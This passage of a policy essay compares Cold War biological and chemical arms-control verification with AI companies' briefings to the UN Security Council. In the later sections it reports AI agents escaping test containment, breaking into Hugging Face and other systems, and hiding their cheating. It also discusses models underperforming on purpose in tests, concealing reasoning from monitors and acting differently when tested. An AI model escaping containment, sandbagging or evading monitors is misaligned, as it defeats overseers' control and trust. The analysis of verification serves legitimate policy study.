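The exchanges did create contacts that proved useful later. The biologist Alexei Yablokov was on the Soviet delegation in May 1988, when Meselson attended as an observer. In 1992 Yablokov, by then an adviser to Yeltsin, wrote the letters of introduction. Shelokov joined the Sverdlovsk fieldwork. In 1997 the American academy recommended that the Pentagon pay for research on infectious diseases with specialists from the former Soviet weapons complex, as RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported.

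### The American, British and Russian visits

President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and he invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. They went to four institutes in January 1991. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. An AI model may similarly behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

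The hosts only partly succeeded in hiding their work. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts closed the plague laboratories to the visitors, falsely claiming a quarantine. In Leningrad, they said that milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could tell that such explanations were false largely because Pasechnik had already told them what the sites were for. A second defector, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

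In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. American and British visitors went to four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of work since 1975 that did not fit a civilian purpose, including hardened production buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. The Russians visited three American sites and one British site in early 1994, most of them drug company plants. The results stayed largely secret. In a written answer to the UK Parliament in 1999, a minister gave the dates of the visits but would not name any of the sites, citing commercial confidentiality.

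The process stalled because Russia would not open its military sites. American and British officials also gave Russia a confidential account of their countries' former weapons programmes, but the account Russia gave in return fell well short of what they had expected. A letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 received no reply, and the process went no further.

Kelly still considered the visits a significant achievement. They confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites and produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention from 1975 to 1991. He also thought the process encouraged Yeltsin to admit this in 1992. Some equipment at Obolensk was destroyed and two other sites changed their use, although Kelly was unsure how much the visits contributed to this. The visits did not establish whether Russia was now complying. They exposed a false account more effectively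 than the academies' meetings had, but the governments still did not trust each other afterwards.

### Annual declarations

The Convention's members have also tried written disclosure. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year about high-containment laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, published research and scientific contacts. In 1991 they added national biodefence programmes, past offensive and defensive work, relevant laws and vaccine factories.

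Participation was a problem from the start. Nikita Smidovich of the Soviet foreign ministry complained to the American academy in May 1988 that few members had taken part and that the latest American declaration had been late. He said that his own government had disclosed more than the rules required. The Soviet declaration included the military facility in Sverdlovsk, which the government said studied how diseases spread but held no pathogens. Outsiders could not check this, and the government was hiding Biopreparat's real purpose.

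Omissions can occur in open societies as well. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence research. Diplomatic sources told Rissanen (2002) that the United States had left this research out of its declarations, which were not public. Kelly adds that the information requested on the form for past programmes is too limited to show how large a programme was or what it achieved.

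A declaration is more useful when somebody can follow up on it. Shelokov suggested using the forms to choose which laboratories to visit, and Meselson hoped the Soviets might open the Sverdlovsk facility now that they had declared it. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that an effective Convention will probably need visits and inspections as well as declarations, which the chemical weapons treaty already has, but they think rapid change is unlikely.

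Members have no agreed way to settle an accusation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the Convention, and the members had no inspectorate of their own to send. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes the formal consultation that September, at which members could not agree whether the allegations had any merit.

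## What chemical and drug companies did in earlier arms control talks

Unlike most of the scientists in the Cold War exchanges, chemical and drug companies owned the things being discussed. Governments wanted to send foreign inspectors into their factories to check compliance with the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Chemical companies mostly helped the governments, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. American drug companies fought routine visits, and talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001.

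### How chemical companies came to support a ban

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry then lobbied successfully to stop the Senate ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such gas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for Congress, traces the industry's later change in attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, also thinks reputation was the main cause. She points out that the industry had once promoted spending on chemical warfare but later refused to make a new generation of chemical weapons for the army.

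The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of American production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected a better treaty if they helped to write it, and knew how bad opposing one would look. In 1987 the association set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met American officials regularly to discuss the negotiations.

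Companies in other countries took longer to agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had been divided over inspections until a conference in Canberra in September 1989. The Australian government had invited diplomats from more than 60 countries and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production. The American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had negotiated privately for months, and the last difficulty was reassuring developing countries that a ban on chemical weapons would not hold back their economies. The companies then pledged to help achieve a global ban. Iran and Iraq, which had accused each other of gas attacks, both joined the agreement, but Libya and Syria did not attend.

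The work that followed the pledge mattered more than the pledge itself. Trade associations from the main producing countries formed a group that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how chemical plants run. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American executives' group, said they had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality".

In June 1991 the companies proposed widening the draft treaty to allow random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft mainly covered plants making chemicals with known weapons uses, and most of those plants were in the West. The change would have made cheating harder and shared the burden of inspection with foreign competitors. The American government liked the idea at first, but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites and helped to narrow the proposal.

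### Trial inspections

Companies and governments also tested the rules at working plants before the treaty was finished. In June 1986, Australia gave the negotiators a paper on one such trial, according to the CBW Events archive. For the third American trial, Monsanto, which had been one of the makers of Agent Orange, opened its agricultural chemicals plant in Luling, Louisiana.

The Luling trial included a test of industrial espionage. A Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant joined the team to find out as much as he could about how it worked. He looked around and read records for two and a half days, and learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, since he had no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. It added that a company wanting a rival's secrets would find it easier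 to bribe an employee than to get a spy assigned to the right inspection.

The companies still had reason to worry. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their information, although victims may have been more likely to reply. The companies' support for the treaty depended on careful inspection procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* quotes the association's president, Fred Webber, telling the Senate that his industry had helped write these procedures and had tested them "over and over again".

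### Managed access in practice

The procedures rest on managed access, which lets inspectors check a declared fact without seeing unrelated secrets. For example, they could check whether a hypothetical plant in Ohio makes the 40 tons of thiodiglycol a year that it declares. Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in ballpoint ink, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas. Researchers from Pugwash and a Swedish peace institute used the same chemical in a 1991 study. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, credits that study with clarifying many technical questions about inspecting industry.

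The treaty sorts chemicals into schedules by their danger and commercial uses, and a company that makes more than one ton of thiodiglycol a year has to report it. The Ohio company tells the American government how much it made, processed, used, imported and exported last year, and what it expects to do next year. The government passes the figures to the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. Because the plant makes more than ten tons, inspectors can visit it up to twice a year.

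An agreement drawn up around the time of the first inspection normally specifies which parts of the plant inspectors can enter. For later visits, the inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for 96 hours. Before they arrive, the plant manager covers a control panel that shows the temperature and pressure of an unrelated process. She also moves some drums whose labels name a supplier and hangs a sheet over an unusual arrangement of pipes.

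The inspectors walk along the thiodiglycol line, compare it with the declaration and check the accounts. If the plant made 40 tons, shipped 34 and has five in its tanks, one ton is missing, and ordinary losses might explain it. If the shipping records add up to only 28 tons, seven are missing, and the inspectors will ask where they went.

Suppose the inspectors also notice a pipe that runs from the line and disappears behind the sheet. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) explains that the inspected country may protect whatever it considers confidential, but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The manager could leave the sheet up and lift one corner to show that the pipe ends in a waste tank. She could also let the inspectors test the pipe's contents for mustard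 gas and nothing else. The inspectors would then know that the pipe does not feed a weapons line, without learning how the company's other process works.

The treaty's formal rules on managed access are for challenge inspections, which a member can demand when it suspects cheating. Routine inspections follow much the same principle, but they work best when inspectors have a specific declaration to check, and they reveal little about undeclared buildings. Challenge inspections are meant to deal with that problem, but no country had requested one by September 2000.

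Early inspections had a good record of protecting secrets. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, testified that 270 inspections and monitoring visits at her department's sites had not, as far as it knew, disclosed any sensitive information (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). But those were military sites, with a large security staff and few commercial secrets.

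### The drug industry and the biological protocol

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would give the Biological Weapons Convention similar checks. They planned annual declarations by relevant laboratories and factories, investigations of suspected violations, and routine visits to declared sites.

The American drug industry's association, PhRMA, accepted the first two in principle and opposed the routine visits. It feared the loss of trade secrets, damage to companies' reputations and more regulation. According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, PhRMA also insisted on due process and a presumption of innocence. In a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, which supported routine visits, PhRMA asked that site managers rather than the government decide what inspectors could see. It also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their own plants.

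Drug industry officials also made a practical argument, telling the trade reporter Lisa Seachrist that visits arranged well in advance were unlikely to uncover weapons production because a cheat could quickly flush the equipment with bleach. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA official, made the best reply in an article published by the Arms Control Association. He argued that visits could be useful even if they caught no one. A country planning a secret programme would ideally hide it in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If inspectors might visit that plant, the country would probably move the work to a hidden site, which is riskier and harder to supply.

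Drug companies also became warier of international inspections after Russian experts visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The United States, Britain and Russia had agreed to exchange such visits, and the State Department coordinated this one poorly. Pfizer took a commercial risk with little to gain, because the visit mainly served the US government, which had to offer access to American sites in order to see Russian ones. The governments kept most of the results secret, so it is hard to judge whether Pfizer lost anything valuable. At Luling, by contrast, Monsanto had helped to test the risk, with one of its own engineers playing the spy.

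Britain and the United States drew different conclusions from trials at other biological plants. The British government's summary report on its practice inspections (1994) describes four, at biotechnology, drug and vaccine plants. Britain concluded from its trials that managed access could protect companies' secrets, while the United States concluded from two trials in 1995 and 1996 that the loss of information was a problem. The verification group VERTIC, in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), called this evidence unsatisfactory.

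### Why the United States rejected the draft

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the 218-page draft of the biological weapons protocol, even with changes. His speech, printed as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), effectively ended six and a half years of negotiation.

Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model does not work for biology. Ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Inspectors would visit a small sample of a nearly arbitrary list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He said that even the most intrusive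 inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

He said that the draft endangered American biodefence research and companies' secrets. A factory's capacity could reveal the size of its market, for example, and a company that used its right to hide something might look guilty. He also objected to other countries' demands to end export controls on biological technology. This dispute could have stopped the protocol even if the United States had accepted the inspections.

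Commercial secrets feature prominently in the speech, and there are other signs of the industry's influence. Like PhRMA, Mahley criticized routine visits much more than investigations into specific suspicions. The industry's demands for managed access had also helped weaken the inspections, and the government then rejected the protocol partly because the inspections were weak.

When asked about this at a press conference the same day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He would probably have denied it even if it were true, but stronger evidence supports him. PhRMA had accepted declarations as part of an effective protocol, whereas Mahley argued that no declaration system could ever be accurate or complete. The government also had its own secrets to protect, including undeclared biodefence research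 that the press reported on weeks later. European biotechnology companies had objected to routine inspections too, yet Britain still pushed for a protocol with managed access.

The drug industry weakened the draft protocol and gave the government a respectable argument against it, but the government would probably have rejected it anyway. The strongest evidence for this is probably the Obama administration's position. It also declined to revive the protocol in 2009, and VERTIC noted that it cited the difficulty of verification and did not mention commercial secrets.

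### Which industry AI companies resemble

FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists PhRMA among the supporters of the chemical treaty, so it was not hostile to arms control in general. The two industries behaved differently largely because they had different things to gain. Chemical companies had a reputation to repair, and they would have lost business if the United States had stayed out of the treaty, which restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with non-members. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber said they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable benefit, and the public already associated them with curing disease.

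Like the chemical companies, AI companies want to shape rules early and look responsible. But no AI treaty yet threatens a company's foreign sales if its government refuses to join. The chemical companies had also left the weapons business before they campaigned for a ban, whereas OpenAI dropped its prohibition on military use in 2024.

For arms control, AI is more like biology than chemistry. Mahley exaggerated how easy chemistry is to monitor, since the United States had about 20,000 chemical plants and ordinary commercial equipment can make a nerve agent. But negotiators could list the dangerous chemicals and set limits in tons. Limits on quantity are much less useful for a germ that multiplies or an AI model that anyone with the file can copy. At the 2000 hearing, the chairman, Christopher Shays, worried that a single microscopic organism could contain the blueprint for a product worth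 hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's weights are similarly valuable and easy to steal. An operator could also replace a model before a visit more quickly than a factory could flush its tanks. The large data centres that train models are easier to find and count, so rules about computing capacity could borrow more from the chemical treaty.

It also matters who speaks for the companies. The chemical industry sent senior executives and plant experts who could say what their companies would accept, and the Canberra pledge covered producers in rival countries. An equivalent for AI would need Chinese developers as well as American ones. PhRMA declined to testify at the 2000 hearing. Some of the drug industry's scientists disagreed with its position, and a group of them brought together by the weapons specialist Amy Smithson concluded that inspectors could tell a legitimate drug plant from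 a disguised weapons plant without taking the drug company's secrets. These scientists were used to American drug regulators, who can arrive unannounced and stay as long as they like. They gave the 2001 draft a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too little time.

In a project published by CSIS (2004), the scientists planned trial inspections with advice from the chemical industry to test their approach. Smithson wrote in 2011 that the American government had still not resumed such trials. The scientists had the experience to judge what inspectors would need, but they could not commit their companies to letting the inspectors in. An AI company's safety researchers could be in the same position if they told a foreign government that outside inspection of their models was workable.

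## What AI companies have done at security forums

Since 2023, AI companies have had several chances to do what chemical companies did in Canberra and Geneva. Their staff have briefed the UN Security Council at three formal meetings, met privately with Chinese experts and signed public commitments at a summit in Seoul. They have mostly used these occasions to warn or reassure governments about AI and to propose rules, and have seldom presented test results.

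### A briefing on testing and two closed meetings

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023 and invited Jack Clark of Anthropic to speak. Clark spoke mainly about testing, according to the verbatim record (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion, because a model's faults and dangerous uses may appear only after its release. He wanted governments to test AI systems much as employers test people for critical jobs in the emergency services or the military. He said there were "no standards or even best practices" at the time for testing the strongest models, and that this gave companies an information advantage over governments.

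He warned that a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons, but he did not report any results from Anthropic's own tests or say how much help its model could give. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had spent six months studying that question with biosecurity experts. They had found that AI could already supply some hard-to-find steps in making a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Chinese officials could read this public testimony, but Anthropic had presented the finding to its home legislature rather than to the Council.

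China, as a member of the Council, heard Clark, and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke next. Clark had cited China's new rules on generative AI, along with European and American policies, as evidence that many governments wanted testing. China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

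The clearest result of the meeting was an advisory board on AI, which did not come from Clark. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced before Clark spoke that he was setting it up. Guterres later credited the board with laying the groundwork for a UN agreement that included an independent scientific panel. In 2026 that panel would bring evidence about company models to governments' attention.

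OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The Financial Times' *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* (2024) made them public. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. China's main AI companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part.

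These meetings came closer than any other episode to using companies as a channel, because experts from a rival state had time to question company staff in private. There is no public evidence that anyone shared a test result. The newspaper reported that participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, and that these then informed discussions around the Council meeting and that November's Bletchley summit. If so, the companies influenced the agenda early. But the account comes from people involved in the talks, who, like Pugwash participants, have reason to think well of their own meetings.

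The Geneva meetings could achieve less because the Chinese companies did not attend. A professor at Tsinghua could discuss research and Chinese policy, but probably could not say how ByteDance tested its unreleased models. If OpenAI had shared confidential findings, nobody on the Chinese side could have offered the equivalent.

### The Seoul commitments

Chinese developers joined the commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, based in Beijing, was one of the original 16 signatories, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Each company promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable and to test whether a model was approaching that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

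The disclosure rules are less useful to a rival state. Companies promised to publish how they were carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase the risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments. If a finding was too sensitive to publish, Zhipu would share it with the Chinese government and OpenAI would share it with the US government, but neither government would learn what the other country's companies had found.

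Most of the original signatories kept the commitments at least in part, but the Chinese ones did worse than average. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 developers with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them risks little besides embarrassment.

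Still, safety commitments spread further in China than the list of Seoul signatories suggests. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set through a domestic industry alliance. They may have been responding more to their own regulators than to the Seoul commitments. The value of either set to a foreign government depends on what the companies then publish, because test results are much more informative than a promise to test.

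### Opposite advice from Meta

The United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The company speaker was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. According to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he told members there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said that current systems could not really reason or plan, and that more capable ones would probably arrive over the next decade or two and would remain under human control.

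LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times and that developers had published 85,000 models derived from them. He asked governments not to let regulation hinder models that anyone can download, the kind Meta released. He agreed with Clark that the strongest models needed rigorous testing, but he did not present any test results either.

At the two meetings, two American companies gave nearly opposite accounts of the danger. Neither offered evidence that diplomats' own experts could examine, so the Council had no good way to know in 2024 which company to believe. Clark's warning has since proved more accurate. By the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, were planning and executing attacks on real computer systems.

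The Council held another debate on AI in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the expected speakers as Guterres and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, and included no company.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

Companies returned a year later, when France convened a meeting on AI and international security. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, spoke first. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke remotely. The Council had prepared with an informal dialogue on 2 September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

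The meeting followed several incidents involving the companies' own agents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that during an internal evaluation in July, OpenAI agents escaped from isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

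These are evaluation findings, although the companies had not planned to make them. The companies had already published them before the meeting, but Bengio gave the Council the bluntest description of the agents' behaviour. He said the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour. His panel had just issued a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

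The Hugging Face case is the best example so far of company evidence reaching a security forum. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that its agents had attacked another company, and the victim had its own records of the attack. A panel created by the UN General Assembly then examined the incident, so governments did not have to rely on either company's account. But the case is evidence of the danger of losing control of AI, which the United States and China share. It does little to resolve either government's fears about how the other will deliberately use AI.

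Almost everything else the company leaders said was a warning or a proposal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes the proposals in detail. Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks. He also wanted a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

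*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. This undercuts the common argument that competition prevents companies from slowing down. A rival government would want to know what OpenAI had slowed, for how long and how outsiders could verify it.

Amodei proposed that states begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then build ways to evaluate the strongest models and verify each other's commitments. Finally, they would adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that matter to global security. The order makes sense because governments already accept that biological weapons are illegal. The second step is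 much harder. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on how to verify a ban on the weapons themselves, and Amodei's ban would cover software that might help to design them.

Xinhua reports only one new technical result from a company, and it concerned the benefits of AI. Amodei described a molecular machine whose discovery Anthropic had announced, and said it might be a new mechanism for editing genes. He was entitled to mention it, but the Council learned nothing from it about how Anthropic's models could be misused.

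Delangue made the most practical proposal about evidence, which was to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outside experts could use these traces to reconstruct an incident instead of relying on the details a company chose to include in its summary. Traces could also reveal attack methods and customers' private data, so a government would probably want some control over who received them.

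### The missing Chinese companies

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to address the meeting. The day before, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would speak. Zhang, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on the day of the meeting, still expected both companies to speak.

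The Chinese companies reportedly invited to address the UN Security Council almost certainly did not speak. The day before the meeting, a French official named only four briefers, none of them Chinese, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). After the meeting, Xinhua's Chinese-language report listed the same four people as the invited speakers. Xinhua is China's state news agency and is very unlikely to have left out a speaker from a Chinese company. It is unclear whether the companies declined, Beijing kept them from taking part, or the early reports were wrong about the invitation.

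Because of their absence, the evidence was as one-sided as it had been in Geneva in 2023. The ambassadors heard about failures at two American companies but no comparable failures in Chinese models. Chinese officials could take this as a sign of American openness or as proof that American companies had lost control of their products. American officials had no new reason to worry less about DeepSeek.

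### How governments replied

The companies' own government publicly rejected their main request. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also quotes him offering to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

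China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. He was more open to international rules than the American speaker, but Xinhua's summary mentions no offer to exchange test results or to have Chinese companies examined.

Russia's reply most directly addresses whether companies can act as a channel between states. Its deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said states should decide on the controls at national level. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. On a strict reading, this would exclude companies from the talks, and requiring consensus would give Russia a veto.

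Britain was the most receptive. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the company leaders were right to admit that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a single set of global safety standards. But Britain had convened both the Council's first AI meeting and the first AI summit, so it probably needed little persuading.

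Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, supported human control but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as criticism of American export controls on advanced chips. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds that Dar backed a Chinese-led initiative for AI cooperation. China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy.

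Dar's concern is a serious problem for companies that want to build trust with test results. If a company shows that its model can find flaws in power grids or banks, listeners may agree that the danger is real but still expect the United States to cite that danger as a reason to deny them the technology. The US government did restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models after the company announced what they could do. A state that expects to lose access because of a finding has a motive to dispute it, even if the test was good.

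The briefing kept AI on the Council's agenda but did not bring the main powers closer to a common position. The members discussed AI and weapons again in November. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Pakistan again asked for limits and Guterres insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

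Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments were discussing one of the companies' ideas without them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of the Council briefing. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports, although officials had already discussed AI at the unproductive Geneva meeting in May 2024. The ministry may have meant the first in a new series, since the two governments had decided in May 2026 to resume talks.

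Roytburg points out that the American proposal resembles the alert system that Amodei requested. But Amodei's speech to the Council on 23 September cannot have caused the proposal, because reports of it had appeared on 21 September. At most, he publicly supported something that officials had already put to China.

Companies may have influenced the proposal earlier. The 2023 workshop that OpenAI hosted with Berkeley had recommended both shared incident reports and hotlines, so the idea had been in print for three years. In September 2026, OpenAI was also recommending common ways to classify incidents, though probably too late to shape what Bessent took to New York. Both facts are weak evidence of company influence, because American officials already had the missile launch notices as a model, and participants in unofficial dialogues had spent years discussing how to handle AI accidents.

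The companies' disclosures are a more plausible influence than their advice. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software, and the governments decided to resume talks in May. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September the United States was proposing a system for reporting AI incidents. The July break-in gave officials a real example of such an incident. The timing fits, but timing alone is weak evidence of influence, as it was for Pugwash.

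The American government's public and private positions are more consistent than they appear. Trump and Kratsios rejected global rules, while Bessent offered China a limited exchange of warnings that would leave both countries free to build what they liked. Governments drew much the same distinction with the missile notices. This suggests that Amodei and Altman took their proposals to the forum where the American government was least likely to accept them. A notification system had a better chance in talks between two governments than in a forum where many countries were asking for a say in American AI policy.

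On 24 September Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the summit the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

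The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China repeated that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

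If Bessent was right, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with the use of nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 commitment in writing, while the evidence for the newer one is one side's description of a conversation. Companies could not use test results to confirm it, because only the two governments know what they agreed.

Company evidence would matter most in the incident channel, but the channel's usefulness will depend on what the two governments count as an incident. Bessent spoke of incidents that affect national security. In the July break-in, one American company's agents attacked another American company, so under a narrow definition Washington might not have had to tell Beijing about it.

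## What an evaluation finding can prove to a rival state

Suppose an American AI company finds that its newest model cannot break into the computers that run a power grid, and the US government passes this finding to the Chinese government. The Chinese official who reads it trusts neither the company nor the US government. The finding can reassure her only if she believes that the company tested the model people will actually use, that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to break in, and that the company did not leave out worse results. She must also believe that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and that the company has no stronger model in reserve.

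### The tested model and its full ability

A model's weights are a computer file, and a standard program can turn any file into a short code called a hash. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. A company could therefore send Beijing the hash of the model it tested without giving the model away. If an inspector later ran the same program on the model in the company's data centre and got the same hash, that model would be identical to the one the company had hashed. But the inspector would need access to the data centre, and she would still have to check that the computers serving customers run the file the company showed her.

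The same weights can also behave differently depending on who runs them. A developer can add filters that block dangerous requests or connect the model to new tools, and an army can remove the filters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). For one experiment, it used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The result is better evidence of what a thief or an army could do with the model than of what a customer would get, and a rival state probably cares more about the thief and the army.

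AISI also gave results for a model it identified only by the code name DERWENT. A foreign government can learn from this that such a model exists, but not who has it.

Models that anyone can download avoid much of this problem. American officials can download DeepSeek's published weights, compute their hash and run whatever tests they like. Chinese officials cannot do this with the leading American models, because customers can only use those over the internet and the companies can change them at any time.

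The testers' effort matters most when the company reports that a model failed. Suppose they let it attack a practice network 300 times and it never gets in. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has about a 22% chance of failing all 300, so the testers could easily miss the ability. An attacker who let the same model try 1,000 times could expect about five break-ins. Better instructions, more computing time or a little extra training might raise the success rate. A company that wants a reassuring result can simply stop testing early, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model was weak or the testing was half-hearted.

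A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but models can now do more without written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve only problems that would take such a student six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

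Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

### Results that a company leaves out

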